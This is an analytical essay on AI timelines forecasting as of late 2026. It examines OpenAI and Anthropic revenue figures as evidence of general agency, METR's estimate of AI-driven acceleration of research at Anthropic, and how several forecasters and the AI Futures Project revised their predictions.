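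One widely reported figure for OpenAI was much too high. At the end of September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported, citing unnamed sources, that its recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. By 8 October, OpenAI had told investors that its run rate was approaching $50 billion. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, reports that the higher figure was an investor's estimate, made after OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said that the run rate had grown by 70 percent during the third quarter. The investor may have wrongly applied that growth to the August run rate, which earlier reports had put above $40 billion, since 1.7 times $41 billion is about $70 billion. The August figure also included a share of Microsoft's sales that OpenAI had stopped receiving around April.

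OpenAI's booked revenue supports the lower run-rate figure, $50 billion. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) gives revenue for the quarter as $10 billion. If the run rate grew steadily by 70 percent over the quarter to reach $50 billion, it averaged about $39 billion, which would bring in $9.7 billion. The same percentage growth to reach $70 billion would have brought in about $13.6 billion.

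The two companies' figures are still not fully comparable, because Anthropic counts sales through cloud companies and OpenAI does not. If a business spends $100 on a model through a cloud company's marketplace, Anthropic may count all of it as revenue, while OpenAI may count none. Anthropic's revenue lead is therefore probably somewhat smaller than it appears.

### How far away is $500 billion?

Patel suggested $100 billion as a threshold because he understood that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft would treat that much revenue as a sign of AGI. In December 2024, The Information had reported that the contract's test was based on profit, and required OpenAI to have systems capable of generating the maximum total profit owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profit is much harder to reach than revenue for a company that made an operating loss of $10.9 billion in a single quarter.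 OpenAI and Microsoft changed the arrangement in October 2025 so that an independent panel would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have built AGI.

Besiroglu's $500 billion is his own figure, and OpenAI's run rate would have to grow tenfold to reach it. The time required depends on the growth rate:

years = ln(500 / present revenue in billions) / ln(annual growth multiple)

| Starting point | Growth needed | Years at threefold annual growth | Years at twofold | Years at 1.5-fold |
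|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's run rate, November 2026: $50 billion | 10 times | 2.1 | 3.3 | 5.7 |
| OpenAI's forecast for the end of 2026: $70 billion | 7.1 times | 1.8 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| Anthropic's third-quarter revenue times four: $68 billion | 7.4 times | 1.8 | 2.9 | 4.9 |

OpenAI's run rate would reach $500 billion around January 2029 if it tripled each year, or in the spring of 2030 if it doubled each year. Besiroglu did not say whether he meant a run rate or a full year's sales. If revenue triples each year at a steady pace, sales over the past twelve months equal (1 − 1/3)/ln 3, or 61 percent, of the current run rate. OpenAI would therefore have had about $300 billion in sales in the year before its run rate reached $500 billion, and its twelve-month sales would reach $500 billion five or six months later.

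OpenAI expects its revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), which relays a report based on unnamed sources. But Hindustan Times reports that the company's run rate hardly changed in October and November and ended nearly 20 percent below its internal forecast for the quarter. These two flat months make threefold growth less likely, though they do not prove that rapid growth is over.

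### Fast-growing companies usually slow down

Even very successful companies have taken years to grow this much. Amazon's annual sales rose from $61 billion in 2012 to $514 billion in 2022, an average of about 24 percent a year. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, grew much faster, from $61 billion in financial year 2024 to $216 billion in financial year 2026. Its sales almost doubled each year, so there is a precedent for roughly twofold growth at this size. But both companies are exceptional. A proper base rate would include every company that reached $50 billion in annual sales, and most of those grew far more slowly.

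A forecaster who expects growth to slow should not use a constant rate. If OpenAI's revenue growth starts at 200 percent a year and halves every year, its run rate would go from $50 billion to $150 billion, $300 billion and $450 billion, and would pass $500 billion in the fourth year. If growth starts at 100 percent and halves every year, the run rate would never reach $500 billion. It would rise to $100 billion, then $150 billion, and level off at about $240 billion.

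A shortage of computing power could also slow revenue growth. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs were 55 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, down from 201 percent a year earlier. At that ratio, $500 billion in annual revenue would require spending $275 billion a year on computing and infrastructure. By early November, Anthropic had signed commitments to pay about $895 billion, mostly for computing, over roughly two decades, which would cover a little over three years of spending at that rate. Computing will probably get cheaper, but sales could still lag behind ability if there are too few data centres.

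Forecasters should also watch the combined revenue of the leading companies, because customers can easily switch between them. OpenAI's sales grew rapidly in the third quarter while Anthropic's growth slowed, which may partly reflect customers choosing Astra over Claude. Together the two companies booked about $27 billion that quarter, an annual rate of $108 billion, though the total is somewhat uncertain because they treat cloud sales differently. At that rate, AI companies as a group have already passed the $100 billion that Patel proposed for OpenAI alone.

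### What would customers be buying for $500 billion?

Patel defended the lower threshold by defining intelligence as the ability to accomplish goals usefully. He argued that AlphaZero would never earn $100 billion, so a system that did would have to be accomplishing many goals. Besiroglu replied that people pay $100 billion for all sorts of things, and Erdil added that they spend trillions on oil.

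The comparison with oil is a good reason not to rely on total revenue alone. Oil is extremely valuable because a modern economy needs so much of it, not because it can do many jobs without supervision. But the comparison also counts against Besiroglu's own threshold of $500 billion, since the world spends much more than that on oil. The threshold's value as evidence depends on whether AI companies could earn that much without general agency.

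Walmart and Amazon have the largest sales of any companies in the world, at roughly $700 billion a year each. With $500 billion in annual revenue, OpenAI would sell more than two-thirds as much as either of them. With $100 billion, it would sell about a seventh as much.

AI companies' revenue is small compared with what workers earn. World output is about $115 trillion a year, and workers receive a little over half, roughly $60 trillion. Revenue of $100 billion equals 0.2 percent of those earnings, and $500 billion equals 0.8 percent.

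The work that AI replaces could be worth much more than AI companies earn from it. If they charged a tenth of what people cost, $500 billion in revenue would correspond to work worth $5 trillion, or about 8 percent of global labour income. If they charged half, it would correspond to only $1 trillion. Competition between AI companies could push prices even lower, so systems with general agency might replace a great deal of labour without earning $500 billion. Failing to reach that threshold would therefore be weak evidence against an agency unlock.

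AI companies could also reach $500 billion in revenue through programming alone. Suppose the world has 30 million professional programmers who cost their employers an average of $50,000 a year, or $1.5 trillion in total. AI companies could earn $500 billion if employers spent a third of that total on AI programming tools, whether to replace some programmers or to produce more software. This could happen before AI copes well with unfamiliar settings, because software is the easiest area for developers to train and check their models in.

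This possibility greatly affects how much a forecaster should learn from the figure. Suppose she starts with a 10 percent credence in an agency unlock, and thinks that an unlock would give one company a 50 percent chance of earning $500 billion by 2030. If she thinks the chance without an unlock is only 5 percent, the likelihood ratio is 10, and reaching the threshold would raise her credence to 53 percent. If she thinks programming tools could bring the company to the threshold in 20 percent of the cases without an unlock, the ratio falls to 2.5 and her credence would rise to only 22 percent.

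### Coding, price cuts and circular deals

Anthropic's accounts do not show how much of its revenue comes from programming. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) names Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, as a key reason for the company's growth. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that more than half of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies, each spent at least $100,000 on Claude in a year. The customers are therefore varied, but a bank, a retailer and a carmaker may all be using Claude to write software.

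Revenue broken down by occupation would be much better evidence of general capability than the total. If AI companies earned similar amounts from accounting, logistics, purchasing and scientific research, a single narrow skill could not explain their sales. The breakdown should exclude revenue that doesn't depend on agency, such as that from OpenAI's advertising business, which has reached a run rate of $3 billion. Advertisers pay to reach the people who use ChatGPT, and a model needs no agency to show them an advertisement.

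Price changes can make revenue misleading in either direction. OpenAI cut the prices of its cheaper models and told investors that usage had risen, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). If a company halves its price and customers buy 80 percent more, it earns 10 percent less even though people are using its models more. A company can also raise its revenue by selling below cost. Anthropic's lower computing costs relative to revenue suggest that selling below cost explains little of its recent growth. OpenAI's case is less clear. Its third-quarter operating loss was larger than its revenue, but much of its spending goes on training future models rather than serving customers.

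Investors also worry about circular deals, in which AI companies and their suppliers fund one another. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, sell it computing power and resell Claude. When Anthropic went public in November, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and other technology companies bought another $26 billion of its shares in a private sale (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut*, 2026).

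Most of this money does not directly add to Anthropic's revenue. If Google buys shares in Anthropic and Anthropic spends the money on Google's computers, Google's sales go up and Anthropic's do not. Anthropic's revenue would depend on the investment boom only if its customers were paying with money from investors hoping for future AI profits, as many AI start-ups probably are.

Circular purchases by a few large partners can't explain most of Anthropic's revenue growth. Its five largest customers, which it has not named, accounted for about a quarter of its $33 billion revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Without them, its revenue would still have been about $25 billion, more than five times the total for all of 2025. It would be harder to detect whether thousands of smaller customers rely on investors' money, but a fall in AI investment would test this.

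### Extrapolating from revenue to an Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project uses revenue to help forecast when an Automated Coder will arrive. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that the project's model first needs an estimate of the "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) that an Automated Coder would require. The forecasters used to base this estimate only on METR's time horizons. In August 2026 they added two alternatives, revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers, because nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need.

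The revenue method relates sales to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI computes for each model from many benchmarks. Revenue rises about tenfold for each 15 points on the index:

future revenue = present revenue × 10^(points gained / 15)

If this relationship holds, a 5-point gain slightly more than doubles revenue, and OpenAI would reach $500 billion after a 15-point gain. To forecast an Automated Coder, a forecaster has to choose the revenue at which AI would have automated programming, then work out the corresponding index score and compute. An error in the chosen revenue has a limited effect on the forecast, because the score rises with the logarithm of revenue. A threefold error changes the required score by about 7 points, which would move the forecast by about six months if the index rose by 15 points a year.

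Forecasters can reasonably disagree about whether the line should be straight on this scale. A straight line is plausible because AI revenue has grown exponentially over several orders of magnitude. But capability and revenue have both risen over time, so a line fitted to past data would show them as closely related even if sales depended mainly on data centres, marketing and customers gradually learning to use the technology.

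Revenue might grow faster than the line as models improve. A customer may pay little for an assistant that completes 90 percent of a job and much more for one that completes all of it, just as unfinished work earns no credit on the Remote Labor Index. Revenue might grow more slowly than the line once companies have adopted AI for the easiest tasks, or if competition drives prices down.

Recent results suggest that benchmark scores predict sales poorly over a few months. GPT-6.2 Astra has the only perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, but people familiar with OpenAI's finances blamed the company's flat revenue largely on the model's weak reception, according to Hindustan Times. Claude Opus 5 led the same benchmark in July, at the start of the quarter in which Anthropic's growth slowed, and Mowshowitz lists it among the models people disliked. But customers were comparing these models with rivals, so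 the results are weaker evidence of how total spending responds when all the leading models improve.

Lifland and colleagues found it somewhat encouraging that all three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. But the methods share much of their evidence. METR measures time horizons mainly on software tasks, the speed-up estimates concern programmers, and programming tools have driven much of Anthropic's growth. If AI is unusually easy to train for software, all three methods could mislead forecasters about other remote work. Revenue from a field such as event planning or legal negotiation, where a computer cannot easily check the result, would be a more independent test.

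## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Lifland and colleagues explained in August 2026 that the AI Futures Project prefers to forecast an Automated Coder from coding uplift rather than from time horizons or revenue. Coding uplift is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. Some forecasters care more about this kind of evidence than about sales or games, though finishing a new game does show what an AI can do today. Their reason is that an AI that speeds up its developers' research could also bring forward the abilities it still lacks, including agency.

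METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) notes that in some economic models, automating AI research compresses many years of progress into months, because better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Even a steady doubling of the pace would cut the nine years Besiroglu gives for three more unlocks to four and a half.

Besiroglu's other rate, which ties unlocks to compute, supports the opposing view. Researchers need chips for experiments as well as for training, and AI that writes research code does not give them more chips. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips for 100 experiments a month, and five of them lead to improvements. If AI lets the researchers prepare 300 experiments, they can still run only 100. AI then helps only if it reduces the compute each experiment needs or picks better experiments. Forecasters call skill at choosing experiments "research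 taste". Models designed poor evaluations for METR, which suggests that they may lack this skill.

People who expect fast progress reply that better algorithms get more out of the same chips, so faster research could make up for slower hardware growth. To judge between these views, forecasters need to know how much faster AI progress has become, but the figures companies publish often measure something else.

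### From lines of code to AI progress

The share of code that AI writes is the easiest figure to collect. At Google, AI generates half of all new code, according to its parent company, Alphabet. But a programmer may spend as long checking the AI's code as she would have spent writing it, so AI can write a large share of the code while speeding up the work little or not at all.

Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week, spending 16 hours writing code and 24 hours choosing experiments and interpreting the results. AI then starts writing 90 percent of the code. She still has to explain what she wants and correct mistakes, so the coding takes her 8 hours instead of 16, and a week's research takes 32 hours instead of 40.

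Now suppose that half of the improvement in the laboratory's models comes from research and half from bigger training runs, which are growing at the same rate as before. AI progress is then 0.5 × 1.25 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.125 times as fast as it was.

| Quantity | How to calculate it | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | AI's lines divided by all lines | 90% |
| Coding uplift | Coding time without AI divided by coding time with it | 2 |
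| Speed-up of research | Research time without AI divided by research time with it | 1.25 |
| Speed-up of AI progress | Models' rate of improvement with AI's help divided by the rate without it | 1.125 |

If coding took no time at all, research would be 1.67 times as fast and AI progress 1.33 times as fast.

It is hard to measure how much AI speeds up coding. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, developers of open-source software took 19 percent longer on tasks when they used AI. In a later study, METR (2026) estimated that developers from the first experiment took 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits 4 percent less. Both of these estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect. METR thinks the true gain could be much larger, because the study tended to lose the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI.

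People's own estimates are far higher. Respondents to a METR (2026) survey estimated a median threefold increase in their speed, but only a 1.4 to 2 times increase in the value of their work. Anthropic staff surveyed in April 2026 estimated an average coding uplift of 4 times. By October, staff using the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The October figures came from informal Slack polls, which METR considered very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing.

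Thomas Kwa, who worked on METR's time horizons, tried to infer researchers' output from the amount of code they produce. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argues that coding agents alone have therefore more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, provided that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. A common economic formula shows how this could work:

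research output = code^a × other work^(1 − a)

Here a is the share of researchers' time spent coding. Eight times as much code multiplies output by 2.8 if a is one half, and by 1.7 if a is one quarter.

Kwa's argument is strongest against the idea that coding and other work must always go together in fixed proportions. If they did, and coding originally took half of a researcher's time, she could do only twice as much of everything even if coding then took no time, so she would have no use for eight times as much code. The extra code must therefore have some value, unless people are wasting it. A reader replying to Kwa gave a possible example of such waste, in which programmers test more product ideas but find good ones no more often than before.

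The code may also be worse. Recent AI agents wrote fixes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them, according to a study described in METR's *Notes*. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

In August 2026, METR began an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic that measured AI progress more directly. METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The researchers had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, and internal surveys, and they interviewed about 15 employees.

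METR's main calculation compares how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025 on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the result, which is that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judges overall that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

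This result depends on METR's scores for three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October, which showed that the faster growth had continued. The public models alone could suggest a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, with no lasting change of pace.

The investigators were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. In the spring, Todd had suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos's results might have come from an unusually large increase in compute that Anthropic could not sustain. He also thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much.

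METR had less direct evidence that AI was responsible. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. The interviews and surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress, but METR found them hard to interpret. Progress can also speed up for other reasons, such as the reasoning models that seem to have driven the earlier acceleration Epoch AI found.

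The size of the speed-up depends heavily on the comparison used. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would inflate the speed-up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic's index rose by 10 points a year in that period and now rises by 19. If the normal rate was 14 points, the speed-up is about 1.4 instead of 1.9.

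Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. He also wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was hard to tell by how much. METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access to their models. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which makes wishful interpretation less likely.

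METR also looked for obstacles and saw no evidence that a shortage of algorithmic ideas, data, or computing power for training or experiments would significantly limit progress over the next 12 months. This is the best available evidence against the view that computing power will soon hold research back. But METR changed its mind about these obstacles several times as it received more data, and Anthropic redacted the analysis.

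### How a twofold speed-up becomes 1.7-fold

Only part of the twofold speed-up comes from AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that METR's findings imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Two simple calculations give similar figures if AI accounts for 80 percent of the speed-up. If the contributions of AI and other causes add, the speed-up due to AI is 1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8. If they multiply, it is 2^0.8, or about 1.74. Using METR's more exact figure of 1.9 instead of 2 gives 1.72 and 1.67.

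The choice between these formulas affects the estimate much less than METR's own uncertainty does. If AI's share stays at 80 percent and the total speed-up is between 1.3 and 3, the second formula gives an AI-caused speed-up of 1.2 to 2.4.

Lifland and colleagues stress that making AI progress 1.7 times as fast is much harder than making employees 1.7 times as productive. For example, only half of the invented laboratory's progress came from research, so research would have to be 2.4 times as fast to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Even instant coding would make its research only 1.67 times as fast. If METR is right, then either AI is helping Anthropic's researchers with much more than code, or research contributes more to progress than it does in the example. The result surprised Lifland and his co-authors enough that they brought their forecasts forward.

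### Does Anthropic disagree?

In September, Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration caused by AI, according to the system card (safety document) it published with Claude Opus 5.5. This differs from METR's twofold figure mostly because METR's figure covers acceleration from every cause. METR's central estimate of AI's contribution is also below two. Mowshowitz reports that the same system card put the speed-up at 1.5 or more.

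Newer data explain some of the remaining gap. The system card for a later model, Claude Haiku 5.5, gave a speed-up of about 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not yet released. The estimates rose from at least 1.5 to about 1.9 in about six weeks, as more models became available for comparison.

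METR thinks that the risk report Anthropic published in August understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's models in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

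### How much research can AI do by itself?

Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning that it does the work under human supervision. In September, Anthropic reported that this share had risen from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. It used its own models for the ratings, so an outside check would be useful. Lifland and colleagues extrapolate the trend to a Superhuman AI Researcher in late 2027. This is an AI that a company would rather rely on than the best human researchers working without AI.

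The share of work that Claude leads does not directly measure how much faster research gets done. If that work used to take up 26 percent of researchers' time and now takes none, they would finish everything 1.35 times as fast (1 divided by 0.74), before counting any help with the other 74 percent. The gain would be smaller if Claude were mainly doing extra tasks that nobody would have bothered with before. The extrapolation also assumes that the remaining work is no harder for AI than the work it has already taken over, although companies presumably hand over the easiest work first.

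OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses this term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, each of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security, a technology news site, reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

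The writer Ramez Naam is sceptical. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), he reads OpenAI's results on its own research tasks as flat. If he is right, progress on benchmarks has not carried over to the company's daily work. But the success rate could also stay flat despite progress if researchers give agents harder tasks as the models improve. OpenAI could test this by running each new model on the same set of old tasks.

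Kirgis and colleagues, who are independent researchers, tested open-ended work more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had written the original papers rejected both of the agents' studies. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers gave similar results. Two studies are a small sample, researchers may judge other people's answers to their own questions harshly, and stronger models have since come out. Still, the agents did well at the engineering and badly at producing research that experts would accept, as we would expect if they lack research taste.

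This is consistent with METR's estimate, because an agent that would choose experiments badly by itself can still greatly help a researcher who already knows which one to run. METR's interviewees at Anthropic said the speed-up comes mainly from AI assisting people rather than working alone, though METR saw signs that AI's independent contributions would soon play a larger part.

### Agency outside AI laboratories

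An AI laboratory is close to an ideal place to use current models, because most of the work is software and the staff know the models' weaknesses better than anyone. AI companies can also run their models with far more computing power than the public can, about 10,000 times as much by a loose estimate from Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes.

The benchmarks have a similar bias. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warns the acceleration may apply only to well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and not to messy ones. Faster progress on well-specified tasks is therefore only weak evidence that models can already cope with an unfamiliar company's systems, colleagues and conflicting instructions.

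METR's estimate should affect a forecaster's dates more than her view of what today's models can do. Suppose she thinks general agency is ten years away at the historical pace of progress. If AI doubles that pace throughout, the wait falls to five years. But perhaps AI can speed up only the half of the work that laboratories can specify and check, and the rest depends on slow experience in real workplaces. If one half must be finished before the other can start, the first takes two and a half years and the second takes five, for a total of seven and a half. Even if AI research became ten times as fast, the total would be five and a half years.

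## How have forecasters changed their views as the indicators moved?

In November 2023, Erdil of Epoch AI, Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and Kokotajlo of OpenAI discussed in writing when AI would transform the world. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI able to do 99 percent of remote jobs was four years away (about 2027), Cotra's was 13 years (about 2036) and Erdil's was 40 years (about 2063). Cotra and Kokotajlo mainly estimated how much computing power such an AI would need and when developers would have it. Erdil gave this method a lot of weight, but he thought it probably missed important considerations and did not provide enough evidence for such an extraordinary prediction.

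The three forecasters agreed that they would substantially shorten their timelines if an AI trained on one genre of video game could learn another very quickly. In practice, they have revised their forecasts mostly because of programming tests, revenue and the pace of work inside AI companies.

### What the three said later

About a year after the dialogue, Cotra explained why her timelines had become much shorter. She had been funding new tests of AI agents on tasks that take experts 15 minutes to a few hours, and had expected agents to need two to three years to master them. By the end of 2024, agents seemed likely to master them in half that time. A reader objected that on one of these tests, on computer security, models had failed all ten attempts at almost every task that took people more than 40 minutes. The reply was that those times came from the fastest professional teams, so ordinary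 professionals would take much longer.

Progress on AI assistants, however, had been slower than she predicted. She had expected one good enough to book her flights and restaurants before agents could do hour-long programming tasks, but it had not arrived. She told Kokotajlo that if she had seen both the assistant and the fast progress on tests, her timelines would have been as short as his. She therefore counted the missing assistant as evidence against short timelines, as conservation of expected evidence requires.

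In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best 50 percent time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. She had started from the long-run trend, which implied slightly less than 20 hours, and added a little in case the faster recent trend continued. By 5 March she considered that forecast much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time, and she now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December. She also wondered whether the measure would still make sense at that length, because people can usually split a month's work into smaller jobs.

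Erdil's clearest mistake was his guess that leading AI companies might need ten years to reach $30 billion or $100 billion in annual revenue. That mistake was a large part of why he cut his median timeline by ten years in early 2025. He thought agency and coherence over long contexts were still improving at about their old pace, so he did not cut it by half or more.

Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that by 27 November 2026 Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, had a median date of 2040 for full automation. His dates are therefore about 2063, 2055, 2045 and 2040, although he may not have meant exactly the same thing each time. Using the invented probabilities from the earlier test for bias, three changes in the same direction would be about four times as likely from an overly cautious forecaster as from an unbiased one. But he gave the 2055 and 2045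 dates only a month apart. If we count the moves to those two dates as one change, the ratio is about 2.6, which is mild evidence that he is still too cautious.

Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved in both directions. At the end of 2024 his median for AGI was still 2027. In 2025 he moved his forecasts to later dates, but by November 2026 he again thought superintelligence would probably arrive in 2027. The gap between his forecasts and Erdil's has shrunk from about 36 years to 13.

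Erdil and Kokotajlo now disagree mainly about whether AI research done by AI could keep speeding itself up through many orders of magnitude of improvement without more chips or human data. Erdil puts the chance of this over the next three years at 10 to 20 percent, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent. Patel had expected a debate, but they agreed on much more than he expected.

### The AI Futures Project's four revisions

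The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, publishes its forecasts often enough to show which evidence changed them. On 31 December 2025 it released a new forecasting model, and its authors' forecasts moved later. Lifland's median for an Automated Coder became early 2032, although his previous median for a slightly more demanding milestone was 2030. At least part of this revision came from a change in method rather than movement in an indicator.

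It also came just as opinion among programmers was turning the other way. Wiblin recalls that in October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" and expected they would take another decade to work. Two months later, after trying newer ones, Karpathy wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

| Revision | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
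|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder: late 2029 | Automated Coder: early 2032 | New forecasting model |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder: mid-2028 | Automated Coder: mid-2030 | METR's time horizons |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: end of 2028 | Superhuman AI Researcher: about 2030 | Coding uplift and revenue |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher: 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

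The group also compared events with *AI 2027*, its early 2025 scenario, and found in February 2026 that progress had been about two-thirds as fast as predicted. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reported that the group now expected AGI between 2029 and 2032. Those years match Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for an Automated Coder, so the article may have confused that programming milestone with AGI.

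In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their dates earlier by a year and a half or more. They gave four main reasons, all involving METR's time horizons: the new task suite, results for new models, a shorter doubling time and Kokotajlo's lower threshold for an Automated Coder. They also noted that Claude Code had reached a revenue run rate of over $2.5 billion within nine months of its release. They gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who expected automated research even sooner, though they acknowledged that many other researchers disagreed.

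The August revision moved the forecast dates only slightly earlier. The larger change was in the evidence, as Lifland and colleagues added coding uplift and revenue to the model. They estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the speed in *AI 2027*. An Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75 percent of that speed and in early 2028 at 60 percent.

In November all the authors concluded that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Lifland and colleagues say the single most important reason was METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration at Anthropic. They take it to mean that AI's effect on the pace of progress was five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

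Even Kokotajlo's version of their August model, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. A result that unlikely can multiply the probability of a hypothesis by more than 25, but it is also a reason to check the measurement. If the total speed-up was 1.3, the low end of METR's range, AI's own contribution was only about 1.2 and the model's error was much smaller. The forecasters looked for flaws in their model but could not reach strong conclusions about what had gone wrong.

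The forecasters' simpler extrapolations put a Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. Most of these methods rely on Anthropic's benchmark scores, staff surveys or automation figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Replies to the November forecast

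Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but not its size. He thought the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 was slightly under 50 percent, and that some people were treating a serious possibility as the expected outcome. He also argued that people should have changed their forecasts months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described rapid progress. But forecasters can reasonably respond more strongly to METR than to the companies, because a company may benefit from exaggerating its progress.

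Naam objected that the forecasters were extrapolating from tests when they now had records of real work. He compared the length of research tasks that AI completed 80 percent of the time inside OpenAI with the lengths predicted by *AI 2027* and METR's trend. Between June and October, the real figure grew much more slowly than predicted, so the gap widened. He used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not published comparable details, so his evidence does not directly contradict METR's findings about Anthropic.

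OpenAI's own research is a more direct challenge. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI used a measure similar to METR's main one and found only a small increase in how fast its models were improving. Many of its employees nevertheless used AI worth tens of thousands of dollars a day, which suggests they found it valuable. OpenAI's result fits the suspicion that Anthropic's speed-up looks large partly because Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow.

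According to Mother Jones, Cotra said some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but she also called for far more and better concrete evidence.

### Why a large panel and a public website give later dates

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel in April and May 2026, months before METR's report. The panel's median date for AGI was 2050, or 2047 among superforecasters. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel gave a median probability of 80 percent. The panel's answers therefore imply roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80 percent), with AGI becoming more likely than not somewhat later.

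The panel's definition requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. This demanding standard cannot explain the gap with the AI Futures Project, whose forecast for white-collar work requires AI to beat top human experts at virtually all tasks. The AI Futures forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, which makes its dates somewhat earlier than an unconditional forecast would be. Most of the gap must come from different beliefs about how quickly AI will improve.

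On Metaculus, the forecast for "weakly general AI" moved later during 2025 and 2026, and stood at August 2028 in late July. The question is narrower than its name suggests, because it resolves only when a single system meets four conditions. The system must pass a type of Turing test, do well on a test of ambiguous pronouns, score well on the SAT mathematics section when given images of the pages, and explore all 24 rooms of the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

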